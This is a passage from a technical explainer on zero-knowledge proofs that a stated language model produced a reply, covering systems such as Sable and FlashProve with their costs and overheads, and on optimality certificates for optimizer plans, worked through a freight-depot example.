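Even a perfectly masked proof doesn't hide everything about the model. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. Failed proofs can leak information too, and Song argues that an outsider who sends many requests could exploit even very rare failures.

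### Three ways to build a prover

Sable, zkGPT and DeepProve use sum-check protocols designed for the operations of a neural network. Proving matrix products this way takes little computation, but developers have to work out a protocol for every new operation. To support the Qwen3 models, for example, Solberg had to add separate constraints for a new normalization step and for choosing which parts of the model process each token.

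EZKL and ZKML instead translate the model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. A developer can describe a new operation with existing building blocks, without changing the prover. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by making a separate Halo2 proof for each layer of a language model and links the proofs with a chain of SHA-256 hashes. Once the model has run, different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

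However, a circuit that contains every multiplication needs about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ of them for two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Circuit designers can avoid most of these with a random test similar to Freivalds'. Wang multiplies each entry of the product by a different power of a random number z and adds the results. This turns the matrix equation into a single equation between sums and reduces the number of constraints to roughly 2 · 4,096², about 3.4 × 10⁷.

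Generating a reply token by token is also awkward in a circuit. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that such a circuit would either grow with the square of the reply's length or have to simulate a computer's memory, which adds considerable overhead. DeepProve, like Sable, checks the finished reply instead.

The most flexible option is a virtual machine, such as Succinct's SP1 or Jolt, which Arun, Setty and Thaler introduced in 2024. The developer writes an ordinary program and compiles it to instructions for a simple processor. The prover then shows that the processor executed each instruction correctly and that every value read from memory was the last one written to that address. The developer doesn't have to design a circuit for the program, and a loop can run as many times as the data require.

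The drawback is that the proof covers every instruction. Each of the 6.9 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in the matrix product also requires loading two numbers and adding the result to a running total, so a straightforward program would execute several hundred billion instructions. Thaler's sum-check for the same product adds only about 0.05% to the multiplications. Virtual machines are therefore better suited to the parts around a model, such as splitting the freight company's prompt into tokens or checking that the recommended depot is on the list of those that may close.

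### Proving that a proof was checked

A verifier is a program, so a prover can generate a proof that the verifier accepted another proof, which is called recursion. The freight company then checks only this outer proof, which can be much smaller. Sable's verifier takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, and its proofs are too large to send with every reply. An outer proof would have to cover only that verifier's work, not the language model's run.

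Recursion can also hide the inner proof. If the outer proof is zero-knowledge, the inner proof becomes part of its private witness, and the client never sees the encoded weights that the inner proof would reveal. Solberg plans to use this method to make Sable suitable for secret weights.

Another use is merging proofs. Wang splits each matrix into small segments, proves each one separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains for the whole model. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model, and the prover never has to fit the whole computation into one circuit. The system alternates between two elliptic curves because a proof made with one curve can be checked efficiently in the arithmetic of the other. A provider could merge the proofs of a day's replies in the same way, so an auditor would have only one proof to check.

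The outer proof adds work for the prover, and the addition is considerable in hash-based systems because their verifiers spend much of their time hashing. Solberg reduced the verifier's work for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million evaluations of BLAKE3, the hash function that Sable uses. Proving one evaluation takes about 2.8 microseconds, so proving all 4.2 million would take about 12 seconds, not counting the commitment to the additional data. Solberg has built this component but not the rest of the outer proof. A hash function designed for finite fields would reduce the computation needed for recursion several times over, but the system's security would then also depend on that newer function.

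To get the smallest proof, a prover can generate a hash-based proof first and wrap it in a pairing-based one. The client receives a few hundred bytes, but the final proof again depends on elliptic curves, and also on a trusted setup if it uses Groth16 or KZG. Anyone who knew the setup's secret could forge the outer proof without a valid inner one.

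## The cost of proving a language model's answer

By late 2026, the fastest systems could prove on a single GPU that an answer came from a stated large language model. Proving this took roughly 40 to 100 times as much computing time as generating the answer. For a request of a few thousand tokens, the proof cost a few cents.

### What the prover pays for

Matrix products account for most of a language model's arithmetic but add little to the proving time. Qwen2.5-32B does about 32 billion multiplications per token. The sum-check for matrix products covers them without requiring the prover to commit to each product. When Sable, Solberg's system, proves a text of 4,096 tokens, the prover therefore commits to only about 20 million intermediate values per token. It also makes about 26 million lookups per token for rounding, softmax and the other steps that rely on tables. Commitments, lookups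 and the constraints that link the values take up almost all of the proving time.

Attention grows fastest with the length of the text. For each token, every attention head computes one score for that token and one for each token before it. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, so the token at position L adds 40 · 64 · L = 2,560L scores. Each score requires one committed value, one lookup and two constraint terms. The 1,000th token adds about 2.6 million scores, and the 16,000th adds about 41 million. All the other steps together need about 21 million lookups per token at any position, so attention needs more lookups than they do from about the 8,200th token on.

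A text of T tokens has 2,560 · T(T + 1)/2 attention scores, which is about 21 billion for 4,096 tokens and 344 billion for 16,384. Solberg measured 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens together, and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens. The long text has about 258 billion more scores than the four short ones combined, and the prover committed to about 283 billion more values, so attention explains nearly all of the difference. Some models limit most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, which would make long texts much faster to prove. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a layer would have about an eighth as many scores for a text of 16,384 tokens.

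Memory limits how long a text the prover can handle. The prover has to commit to the intermediate values of the whole model before it receives the challenges, and it needs those values again to answer them. For 16,384 tokens, the values take up several terabytes, and the GPU in Solberg's tests has 96 GB. Sable stores only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the rest. It computes each layer three times in total, at about 42 milliseconds each time for 4,096 tokens, which adds up to about 8 of the proof's 92.5 seconds. The prover still ran out of GPU memory on a single text of 32,768 tokens, and on eight texts of 4,096 tokens in one proof.

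Older designs reach their limits much earlier. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured zkGPT's memory use on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It rose from 240.5 GB for 64 tokens to 532.4 GB for 256. Using more than 16 processor threads didn't make zkGPT faster, because the extra threads spent their time waiting for memory.

zkComposer divides the model, and optionally the text, into parts with a separate proof for each. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment to the values that pass between them, so the provider cannot change those values at the boundary. Proving the parts in parallel was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT, and proving them one after another reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. DeepProve also distributes its work, which raises its speed to 1,855 tokens per minute, according to Gailly and colleagues. Parallel proving shortens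 the wait, but the provider has to pay for the additional machines.

### One proof for a finished reply

zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024, takes 803 seconds to produce one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. According to Solberg, that time is for 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate which assumes that a model, which writes its reply one token at a time, needs a separate proof for each token. At 803 seconds each, 2,000 proofs would take about 18 days. The estimate also adds 23 days for commitments, although zkLLM commits to a model only once, in 986 seconds.

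A single run over the finished text is enough because a mask in the attention step sets the share of every later token to zero. The model's scores for the word after "Close" are therefore the same whether the text ends there or continues with "the northern depot". Checking the choice of each token adds little work. When Solberg switched from choosing the top token to random sampling for a 16-token reply, the proof needed 304 more lookups on top of about 108 billion.

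In the earlier example, with a 100-token prompt and a 50-token reply, separate proofs would cover texts of 100, 101 and so on up to 149 tokens, for a total of 6,225 positions instead of 149, about 42 times as many.

This only works if later tokens don't affect how the model rounds earlier values. If the rounding scale depended on the largest value computed across the whole text, a large value near the end would change the rounding at the beginning, and the single run would not reproduce what the model did when it wrote the first words. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with scales that depend on the weights but not on the input.

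One system proves 512 tokens of GPT-2 at 0.40 seconds per token, a reported 767 times faster than zkGPT. Checking takes 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT. That zkGPT checking time is about 8.5 seconds per token, so the comparison apparently counts 512 separate zkGPT proofs. Much of the 767-fold gain probably comes from using one proof instead of 512.

The same method works for an AI agent, whose text alternates between its own output and results from outside tools. zkAgent proved a run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds, with additional proofs that the tool results were authentic.

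### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, each with 768 intermediate values, and uses 8 of them per token. The proof therefore has to cover 8 · 768 = 6,144 intermediate values per token and layer instead of 128 · 768 = 98,304.

The prover also has to show that the router selected those experts. Sable does this with a threshold. Suppose four experts score 9, 4, 7 and 2, and the model uses the best two. The prover supplies the threshold 7 and shows that the selected experts score at least 7 and the other two score lower. Ties need a fixed rule. The check takes one comparison per expert, which is far less work than running the expert.

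The saving applies to the computation for each token, not to the weights the prover must store, because different tokens use different experts. If the router chose evenly at random, the chance that a given expert was still unused after 100 tokens would be (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, moves the weights of Llama 4 Maverick through the GPU in segments about the size of a layer and needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory, according to Help Net Security. Song's FlashProve-Next never reads the weights of unused experts, but the encoded weights take up about 32 bytes per parameter, which would be nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

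Activating fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model doesn't reduce all of the proving work. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, but Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens took only 30% less time, at 84.7 seconds compared with 121.8. Solberg attributes this partly to attention and partly to the commitment, which covers all 30.5 billion weights. The advantage was larger when four texts shared the work on the weights, with Qwen3-30B-A3B taking 182 seconds and Qwen3-32B taking 486.

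FlashProve needs 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of proving time per active parameter and token. Sable needs 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.48 to 0.75 for the dense model Qwen2.5-32B. The FlashProve result shows that a mixture of experts can take about as little time to prove as a dense model with the same number of active parameters, at least for texts of 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the computation.

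### Published speeds

The table starts with a benchmark from January 2023, when proving a language model's output was not yet feasible. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues at Modulus Labs, 2023) compared six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of matrix products and activation functions. The zkGPT row comes from Qu and colleagues. The original zkLLM result is for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the table also includes a later measurement for a 7-billion-parameter model from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Dashes mark missing values.

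| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus benchmark, 2023 | Small perceptron | – | – | 0.6 s with zkCNN's method | – | – | – |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
| zkLLM, measured in 2026 | Llama-2-7B | – | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | – | 16-core CPU | Under 25 s | – | – | Yes |
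| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | – | – | 174 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | – | – | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2 | 512 | – | 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s | – |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 s (about 110 tokens per second) | 18.8 MB per text | 17 to 21 s | Yes |

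Sable and FlashProve are the easiest to compare because both prove integer versions of large models on one GPU with hash-based commitments. They need similar resources per active parameter for Sable's dense model, but they prove different statements, as described earlier. Checking every token of the reply, as Sable does, seems to add little time, because Ticong reports that FlashProve was no slower when it did the same.

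The GPT-2 rows use the same model, but little else about them is known to match. DeepProve's 174 tokens per minute and zkAgent's 150 are close, and a faster machine could account for the difference. Solberg notes that zkGPT's result was published without the number of tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 cores.

GPT-2 results are also a poor guide to proving time for larger models. zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token on GPT-2, about 18 times as long as Sable takes on a model with about 260 times as many parameters.

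Even measurements of the same system can vary widely. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a new run of zkLLM's public code that took 47.8 seconds per layer for 2,048 tokens, or about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, the number in Llama-2-7B. This is about four times the 388 seconds in the table. The run used a revised version of the code, artificial weights and a slower type of GPU connection. If such details can change the result fourfold, a twofold difference between two rows of the table is weak evidence that one design is better.

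Some systems save time by proving only part of the computation, so their speeds should not be compared directly with those of systems that prove all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test on a 70-billion-parameter model divided into 163 chunks. The provider committed to the values at all chunk boundaries but proved only five chunks. Proving the five chunks took 1,259 seconds on ordinary processors, and checking took 46.3 seconds. A provider that falsified a single chunk would usually escape detection. Proving took less time than running the integer version of the model on a single processor thread, which accounted for 97.4% of the time for the request.

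### How the baseline changes the overhead

Proving overhead is the time taken to produce a proof divided by the time taken to run the computation it covers. Running that computation more slowly therefore lowers the overhead, even though the proof takes just as long to produce.

Solberg's engine for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B takes 1.86 seconds to process a prompt of about 4,080 tokens and generate 16 more. The proof takes 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long, and in the longer tests the factor is 45 or 41. But SGLang, a common program for serving language models, takes about 1.06 seconds to do the same work with an 8-bit floating-point version, and the proof takes about 90 times as long as that. The factor of 90 is a better estimate of the overhead of offering proofs, since a provider that didn't offer them would probably serve the faster version.

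The effect is even clearer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Proving it takes much more work per active parameter, but its overhead is only 17 for 4,096 tokens because Solberg's engine generates text slowly with this model, at 201 milliseconds per token. If the baseline includes only prompt processing, the overhead rises to 41.

The overhead also depends on the length of the reply. Generating a token usually takes much longer than reading one from the prompt, but both take about the same time to prove. Suppose the freight company sends 4,096 tokens about its depots and gets a reply of 512. If proving time grows in proportion to length, the proof takes about 104 seconds. Solberg's engine needs about 20 seconds for this request when it handles nothing else, so the overhead is only about 5. With 32 such requests at once, the proof for each takes just as long, but the engine uses the server more efficiently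 and needs only about 2.4 seconds per request, so the overhead rises to about 43.

For FlashProve, Anthropic compared the proving time with the serving time on a busy server that used vLLM, another common serving program, to run an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100 GPUs. According to Help Net Security, the overhead per GPU was a factor of about 72 across the runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. At 110 proved tokens per second, a factor of 72 means that each GPU in the server processed about 7,900 tokens per second. Dividing the whole server's speed by that of the single proving GPU would give a factor of 576 instead.

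This baseline consists of prompt processing, as Ticong notes, so it leaves out the slower work of generating replies. It suits a proof that checks one token after a long prompt. The overhead would be lower for requests with long replies.

The overhead factor is often higher on smaller systems. Sanjaya and colleagues ran GPT-2 in 94.55 milliseconds on the machine where the zkGPT proof took 147.7 seconds, a factor of about 1,560. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a range of 24 to about 1,000 for DeepProve and reports new measurements of 249 to 341 for one layer of a model.

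A published overhead factor may not match the times behind it. Cao and colleagues put the overhead in their benchmark at a factor of around 1,000. But noze, an Italian IT company, points out in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* that the times given for that comparison are 0.6 seconds for the proof and about 0.008 seconds for the network, a ratio of 75.

### The price of one request

Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU. A 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds, so it costs

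92.5 / 3,600 × $2.50 ≈ $0.064,

or 6.4 cents. If four texts of this length share a proof, each costs 4.4 cents, because the work on the weights is shared. A text of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Per million tokens, these prices are about $16, $11 and $17. Without a proof, the 4,096-token request takes about a second of GPU time with the 8-bit version, which costs less than a tenth of a cent.

For a one-off decision about closing a depot, a cost of 6.4 cents and a wait of a minute and a half are negligible. A provider with a million such requests per day would pay about $64,000 per day and need about 1,070 GPUs for the proofs alone. Each day's proofs would take up about 141 terabytes. The provider would probably make proofs only for clients that asked for them. With an integer version of the model, it could do this long after replying, because running the model again gives exactly the same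 values.

The 6.4 cents covers only the GPU time of a machine that is already set up. The first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds, mostly to compile the GPU programs, which happens once per machine and GPU type. The client also has to download 134.8 MiB and use 18.8 seconds of processor time for the check.

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time. If an H100 also cost $2.50 per hour, the request would cost about 0.65 cents, and four such requests would cost 2.6 cents. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes but adds almost nothing to the cost per request, since one commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. But 110 tokens per second is the combined speed for a batch of 24 requests, which takes 223 seconds. If all the proofs in the batch finish together, each client waits nearly four minutes.

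### FlashProve, VerInf and Attestable

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and Anthropic released it on 2 November 2026. The release includes a technical paper, *FlashProve: Hash-based proofs of LLM inference at 400 billion parameters*, and a GitHub repository with the prover, two verifiers, a specification and machine-checked proofs about the protocol. Anthropic's research page, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, introduces the work.

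Anthropic writes that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Infobae reports that Anthropic suggests several other uses, such as detecting a compromised server or showing that a particular model carried out a security analysis.

FlashProve is a research prototype. It is limited to 1,024 tokens, does not support random sampling, and, according to Infobae, works only with mixture-of-experts models. The repository describes the code as unmaintained. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that work on the system continues but that neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to deploy it.

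Anthropic's report describes earlier systems as orders of magnitude slower. In its example, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token. That is more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve takes. This figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

The systems' developers reported most of the other speeds in this section, but outsiders can check several of them. Solberg published Sable under the MIT licence, with the scripts used for every measurement, and Anthropic published FlashProve under the Apache 2.0 licence. Other researchers have already measured zkLLM and zkGPT themselves, with the differences described above.

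No such check is possible for Attestable, which announced $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026. In its launch post, the company claims that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that it solved the problem. According to noze, the company's technical post gives more modest "alpha results" for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. The speeds are 53 tokens per second for a single text of about 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of about 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and checking one takes 157 to 648 milliseconds. The model's matrix products use integers, while most other steps use floating-point arithmetic.

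Attestable's proving speeds are plausible. For texts of the same lengths, Sable reaches about 41 and 65 tokens per second with a model of similar size, on a GPU about equal to an H100 in Solberg's cost model. The small proofs and fast checks would be a much larger advance, since Sable's proofs for these lengths are at least 30 times bigger. But Attestable has not published its code or a soundness analysis, or named its proof system. A weaker proof system could also produce small proofs and fast checks, so we can't tell from the published figures alone whether Attestable's system would reject a false claim.

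## Proving that an optimizer produced a plan

An optimizer searches for the best plan under given limits. A provider can claim that a particular solver, run with particular settings, returned a plan. This is a claim about provenance, like the claim that a particular language model produced a reply. The provider can also claim that no feasible plan (one that respects all the limits) beats this plan by more than a stated gap. This is a claim about quality, as measured by the objective, and for many problems it takes much less computation to prove.

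### A bound built from the limits

Suppose the freight company keeps both depots for now and plans its daily trips, x from the northern depot and y from the southern one. A northern trip earns 3 and a southern trip 2, in hundreds of dollars. The company has four drivers, who make one trip each. A northern trip needs one hour of crane time and a southern trip three, and the crane is available for six hours. The northern depot can handle three trips. The problem is then to

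maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, since the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. The best plan is (3, 1), with a value of 11. To confirm that nothing beats it, double the first limit and add the third:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 · 4 + 3, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The multipliers (2, 0, 1) solve the dual problem, which is to find the lowest bound that the limits imply in this way. The multipliers can't be negative, and the combined weights must be at least 3 for x and 2 for y. If a linear program has a best plan, the lowest such bound equals that plan's value. The multipliers are therefore an optimality certificate that anyone can check by hand.

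Suppose the provider uses an interior-point solver, which approaches the best plan through the inside of the feasible region, and stops it early at (2, 1). This plan has a value of 8. The provider can give a valid proof of every step of the run, but the company still loses 3 a day. The certificate shows the loss, because 11 − 8 = 3.

A dishonest provider cannot make the gap look smaller than it is. The multipliers (2, 0, 0) are invalid because twice the first limit is 2x + 2y ≤ 8, which does not bound 3x + 2y. If they were accepted, the bound would be 8 and (2, 1) would look optimal. The gap can look larger than it is if a provider carelessly chooses valid multipliers that give a loose bound. For example, (3, 0, 0) gives a bound of 12, so the gap for (2, 1) appears to be 4.

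The certificate works no matter how the provider found the plan. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) applies this to learned models that stand in for a solver when grid operators decide how much each power plant should produce. Any feasible plan and valid multipliers are enough to compute a gap, even if the best value is unknown. A neural network could propose both without a proof that it ran correctly.

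### Putting the check in the circuit

None of this requires cryptography if the recipient has the data. The provider sends the plan and the multipliers, and the recipient does the arithmetic. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the data are secret. For example, the freight company might want to show the drivers' union that its plan is the best one without revealing what its customers pay. To do this, the company commits to the prices and limits and includes the multipliers in the witness.

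For the example, the circuit needs eleven checks:

- The plan respects the three limits.
- The combined weights are large enough for x and for y.
- None of the five numbers in the plan and the multipliers is negative.
- The bound equals the plan's value, or exceeds it by no more than the stated gap.

The circuit leaves out the solver, which greatly reduces the proving work, even for the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. In the example, it could go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 1). A circuit has a fixed size, so one that included the solver would have to allow for the largest number of moves that any input might need. Each move also reads table entries whose positions depend on the data, and compares fractions, both of which take a lot of computation to prove.

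Angel, Blumberg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, put the direct approach at over a million multiplications for a linear program with three variables and three equations. Their alternative is a compiler called Otti, which takes a C program describing the problem, derives the dual problem and writes a circuit for the checks. An ordinary solver finds the plan and the multipliers outside the circuit, and a proof system called Spartan then proves that they pass the checks.

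Otti handles three classes of problems, including linear programs, which it verifies with the checks above, and semidefinite programs. In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a matrix X for which vᵀXv is not negative for any vector v. Testing every v is impossible, so the prover supplies a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = X. For example, if X = [[4, 2], [2, 5]], then L = [[2, 0], [1, 2]] works. For some semidefinite programs, the dual bound can't certify the best plan, so Otti also requires a starting plan strictly inside the limits.

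The third class is problems that people solve with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. These have no dual certificate in general. Angel and colleagues tested only linear classifiers, on data that a flat boundary separates perfectly. They check that no training example would still move the boundary.

The table gives circuit sizes in constraints, which are equations with one multiplication each. The last column compares the time for solving and proving with the time for solving alone.

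| Problem class | Test problems | Constraints | Proof size | Average overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 28 from the Netlib collection | 37,000 to 3.6 million | 20 to 81 KB | About 40 |
| Semidefinite programs | 11 from SDPLIB | 3.0 to 7.0 million | 79 to 80 KB | About 30 |
| Linear classifiers | 20 data sets from PMLB | 4,700 to 6.8 million | 11 to 80 KB | About 80 |

Proving took between 0.1 and 19 seconds. Solving and proving the largest linear program, scsd8, which has 2,750 variables and 398 equations, took under 6 seconds. On the same machine, the earlier compiler that Otti extends could handle at most 5 variables and 4 equations, and that problem produced more constraints than scsd8 does in Otti.

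The prototype reached its limits sooner on the other two classes. It handled semidefinite programs whose matrices had at most 16 rows, but failed on slightly larger ones. The prover ran out of memory on the largest classifier, so Angel and colleagues checked a random half of the 6,598 training examples. This check misses a false solution half the time if the solution fails on a single example, and about once in a thousand times if it fails on ten.

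"Optimal" in Otti means optimal up to rounding. Otti stores numbers with 32 binary digits after the point and accepts two values as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

For scsd8, the plan and the multipliers together are 3,148 numbers, or about 25 KB at eight bytes each. Otti's proof is 81 KB. If the recipient already has the data, secrecy is therefore the only reason to send the proof instead of the plan and multipliers.

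How long the proof takes compared with solving the problem also depends on how the parties solve it. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022) is about air traffic management, where several parties have to find an assignment together without sharing their data. Solving a problem on hidden data is slow, and generating the proof of optimality took less time than solving the problem.

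### Inequalities as square roots

Most of Otti's constraints come from checking inequalities, which it does by splitting numbers into binary digits. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check an inequality with one constraint.

The method relies on the fact that a number has a real square root only if it is not negative. The plan (1, 1) uses two of the four drivers, so the slack is 2. The prover supplies t = 1.41421…, which must satisfy t² = 2 within a small tolerance. A plan with five trips has a slack of −1, and no real number has a square near −1.

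This trick would fail in a finite field. In the field with 97 elements, for example, 22² = 484, which equals −1. Spain therefore makes the prover commit to t as an ordinary fraction before the verifier picks the field by choosing a large random prime. The prover shows that the squared errors of all constraints add up to nearly zero. For linear programs, the tolerance was 2⁻³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

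DeStefano and colleagues reran Otti on five of its linear programs. Both systems used a single processor thread, and the prover ran on a newer machine than the verifier.

| Problem | Constraints, Otti and Spain | Proving time, Otti and Spain | Checking time, Otti and Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| afiro | 36,800 and 111 | 0.27 s and 0.033 s | 0.16 s and 0.014 s |
| sc105 | 113,000 and 372 | 0.49 s and 0.062 s | 0.32 s and 0.017 s |
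| adlittle | 181,000 and 292 | 0.93 s and 0.062 s | 0.48 s and 0.017 s |
| scagr7 | 229,000 and 455 | 0.90 s and 0.062 s | 0.54 s and 0.017 s |
| scsd8 | 3.42 million and 5,900 | 9.9 s and 0.32 s | 8.9 s and 0.030 s |

Proving time falls much less than circuit size, because each constraint takes longer to prove in Spain. Spain's prover takes 4 times as long as solving the problem for scsd8, but 180 times as long for the tiny problem afiro.

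DeStefano and colleagues note that checking the proof for scsd8 takes a tenth of the time of solving it on the same machine. I think this comparison overstates the proof's advantage, since a client with the data could check the multipliers directly. Spain is not zero-knowledge and needs a live exchange with the verifier, so it can't yet help the company that wants to keep its prices secret. DeStefano and colleagues leave adding zero-knowledge and removing the live exchange to future work. If someone does both without losing much speed, proofs of optimality for linear programs of this size will take well under a second.

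### Whole numbers and impossible plans

Trips come in whole numbers. The best plan in the example happens to be whole, but the dual bound is usually higher than any whole-number plan can reach. If the northern depot had time for only 2.5 trips, the best value with fractional trips would be about 9.83. The best whole-number plan would be (2, 1), with a value of 8, so the dual certificate would prove only that the plan is within about 1.83 of the optimum, even though it is optimal.

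Rounding down closes the gap. Since x is a whole number and at most 2.5, it is at most 2. Adding 2/3 times the crane limit to 7/3 times x ≤ 2 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 8.67. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 8.

Larger problems need many such steps, and case distinctions. The VIPR format records them as a list of statements, each following from earlier ones by one of a few simple rules. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), VIPR was the first general format for branch-and-cut solvers, the usual kind for these problems, and it covers proofs of optimality, bounds and infeasibility. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* extends these certificates to more solver techniques, such as simplifying the problem before solving it.

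A solver doesn't have to produce its own certificate. *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) shows how to build one without access to the solver's inner workings. On generated problems, these certificates were nearly always much more compact than those from the exact mode of SCIP, a well-known solver. On a standard collection of harder problems, each method solved some that the other could not.

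A circuit could check such a list line by line, so in principle these certificates also work in zero knowledge. But the list can be extremely long for hard problems, and a longer list would take more computation to prove. In that case, a provider can stop at a bound that is practical to prove and state the remaining gap.

When a provider reports that no feasible plan exists, the client should be able to check the claim, because it could also be an excuse. Suppose a contract requires at least three northern trips (x ≥ 3) and two southern trips (y ≥ 2). Adding these gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the limit x + y ≤ 4. By Farkas' lemma, any set of conflicting linear limits has a combination like this that produces a contradiction. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) uses such combinations to prove that systems of inequalities have no solution, while keeping part of each system secret.

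### When the run itself needs a proof

Some problems have no useful certificate. In a convex problem, where any mix of two feasible plans is feasible and the objective has no false peaks, a plan that meets the standard optimality conditions is guaranteed to be the best under mild assumptions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that without convexity, the best plan must still meet these conditions, but worse plans can meet them too. Companies often solve such problems with heuristics, which search for a good plan without any guarantee.

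A simple heuristic for the original example starts with no trips and adds them one at a time, tossing a coin to choose the depot whenever a trip from either would fit. With probability 3/4 it ends at (3, 1). But if the first two tosses both favour the south, it ends at (0, 2), where no further trip fits and the value is only 4. The northern depot then has no trips, which looks like a reason to close it.

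In this small problem, the dual certificate would expose the bad plan. Without a dual certificate, the provider could still prove, with little computation, that the plan is feasible and what its objective value is. A proof of the run would also show that the published heuristic, with its published settings, produced the plan. How useful that is depends on the heuristic's record. If an outside evaluator found that it usually comes within 5% of the best known plans, the recipient has some reason to expect the same here.

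The record doesn't show whether the operator ran the optimizer several times and picked one of the results. As with language models, the seed should therefore be a hash of the committed data and a nonce from the recipient. The settings also have to be reproducible. A 60-second limit gives different plans on fast and slow machines, so the limit has to be a number of steps.

Virtual-machine provers could prove such a run from the heuristic's ordinary code, but DeStefano and colleagues know of none that supports floating-point instructions. The developer would have to rewrite the heuristic in whole-number arithmetic or simulate each floating-point operation.

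In other cases a certificate exists but leaves the operator too much choice. If a northern trip earned 1 and a southern trip 3, the plans (3, 1) and (0, 2) would both have the best possible value, 6. An operator could choose (0, 2), which leaves the northern depot idle, and prove that it is optimal. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) removes this choice by adding a small bonus for x and a much smaller one for y. With bonuses of 0.01 and 0.0001, (3, 1) is worth 6.0301 and (0, 2) only 6.0002. The only optimal plan is then (3, 1), and a dual certificate can prove that the operator returned it.

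Laws and contracts often prescribe a procedure for the same reason. Suppose Ana prefers school S and Ben prefers school T, while S prefers Ben and T prefers Ana. Giving both students their first choice is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, and so is giving both schools theirs. If the rules say that students propose first, only the first outcome is correct, so a proof of stability is not enough to show that the rules were followed.

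Even then, the circuit doesn't always have to repeat the procedure. Suppose the bids are 10, 8 and 5 in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The circuit only has to check that the winner bid 10, that nobody bid more, and that the price of 8 is the highest of the other bids. The checks have to allow only one outcome, as they do here unless there is a tie.

A lottery has no best outcome, so its fairness depends entirely on the procedure. The operator could commit to the list of applicants, wait for a public random number, and hash that number with each applicant's position on the list. The three applicants with the lowest hashes win. If the operator knew the random number before fixing the list, it could reorder the applicants until a friend won.

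### The objective and the data

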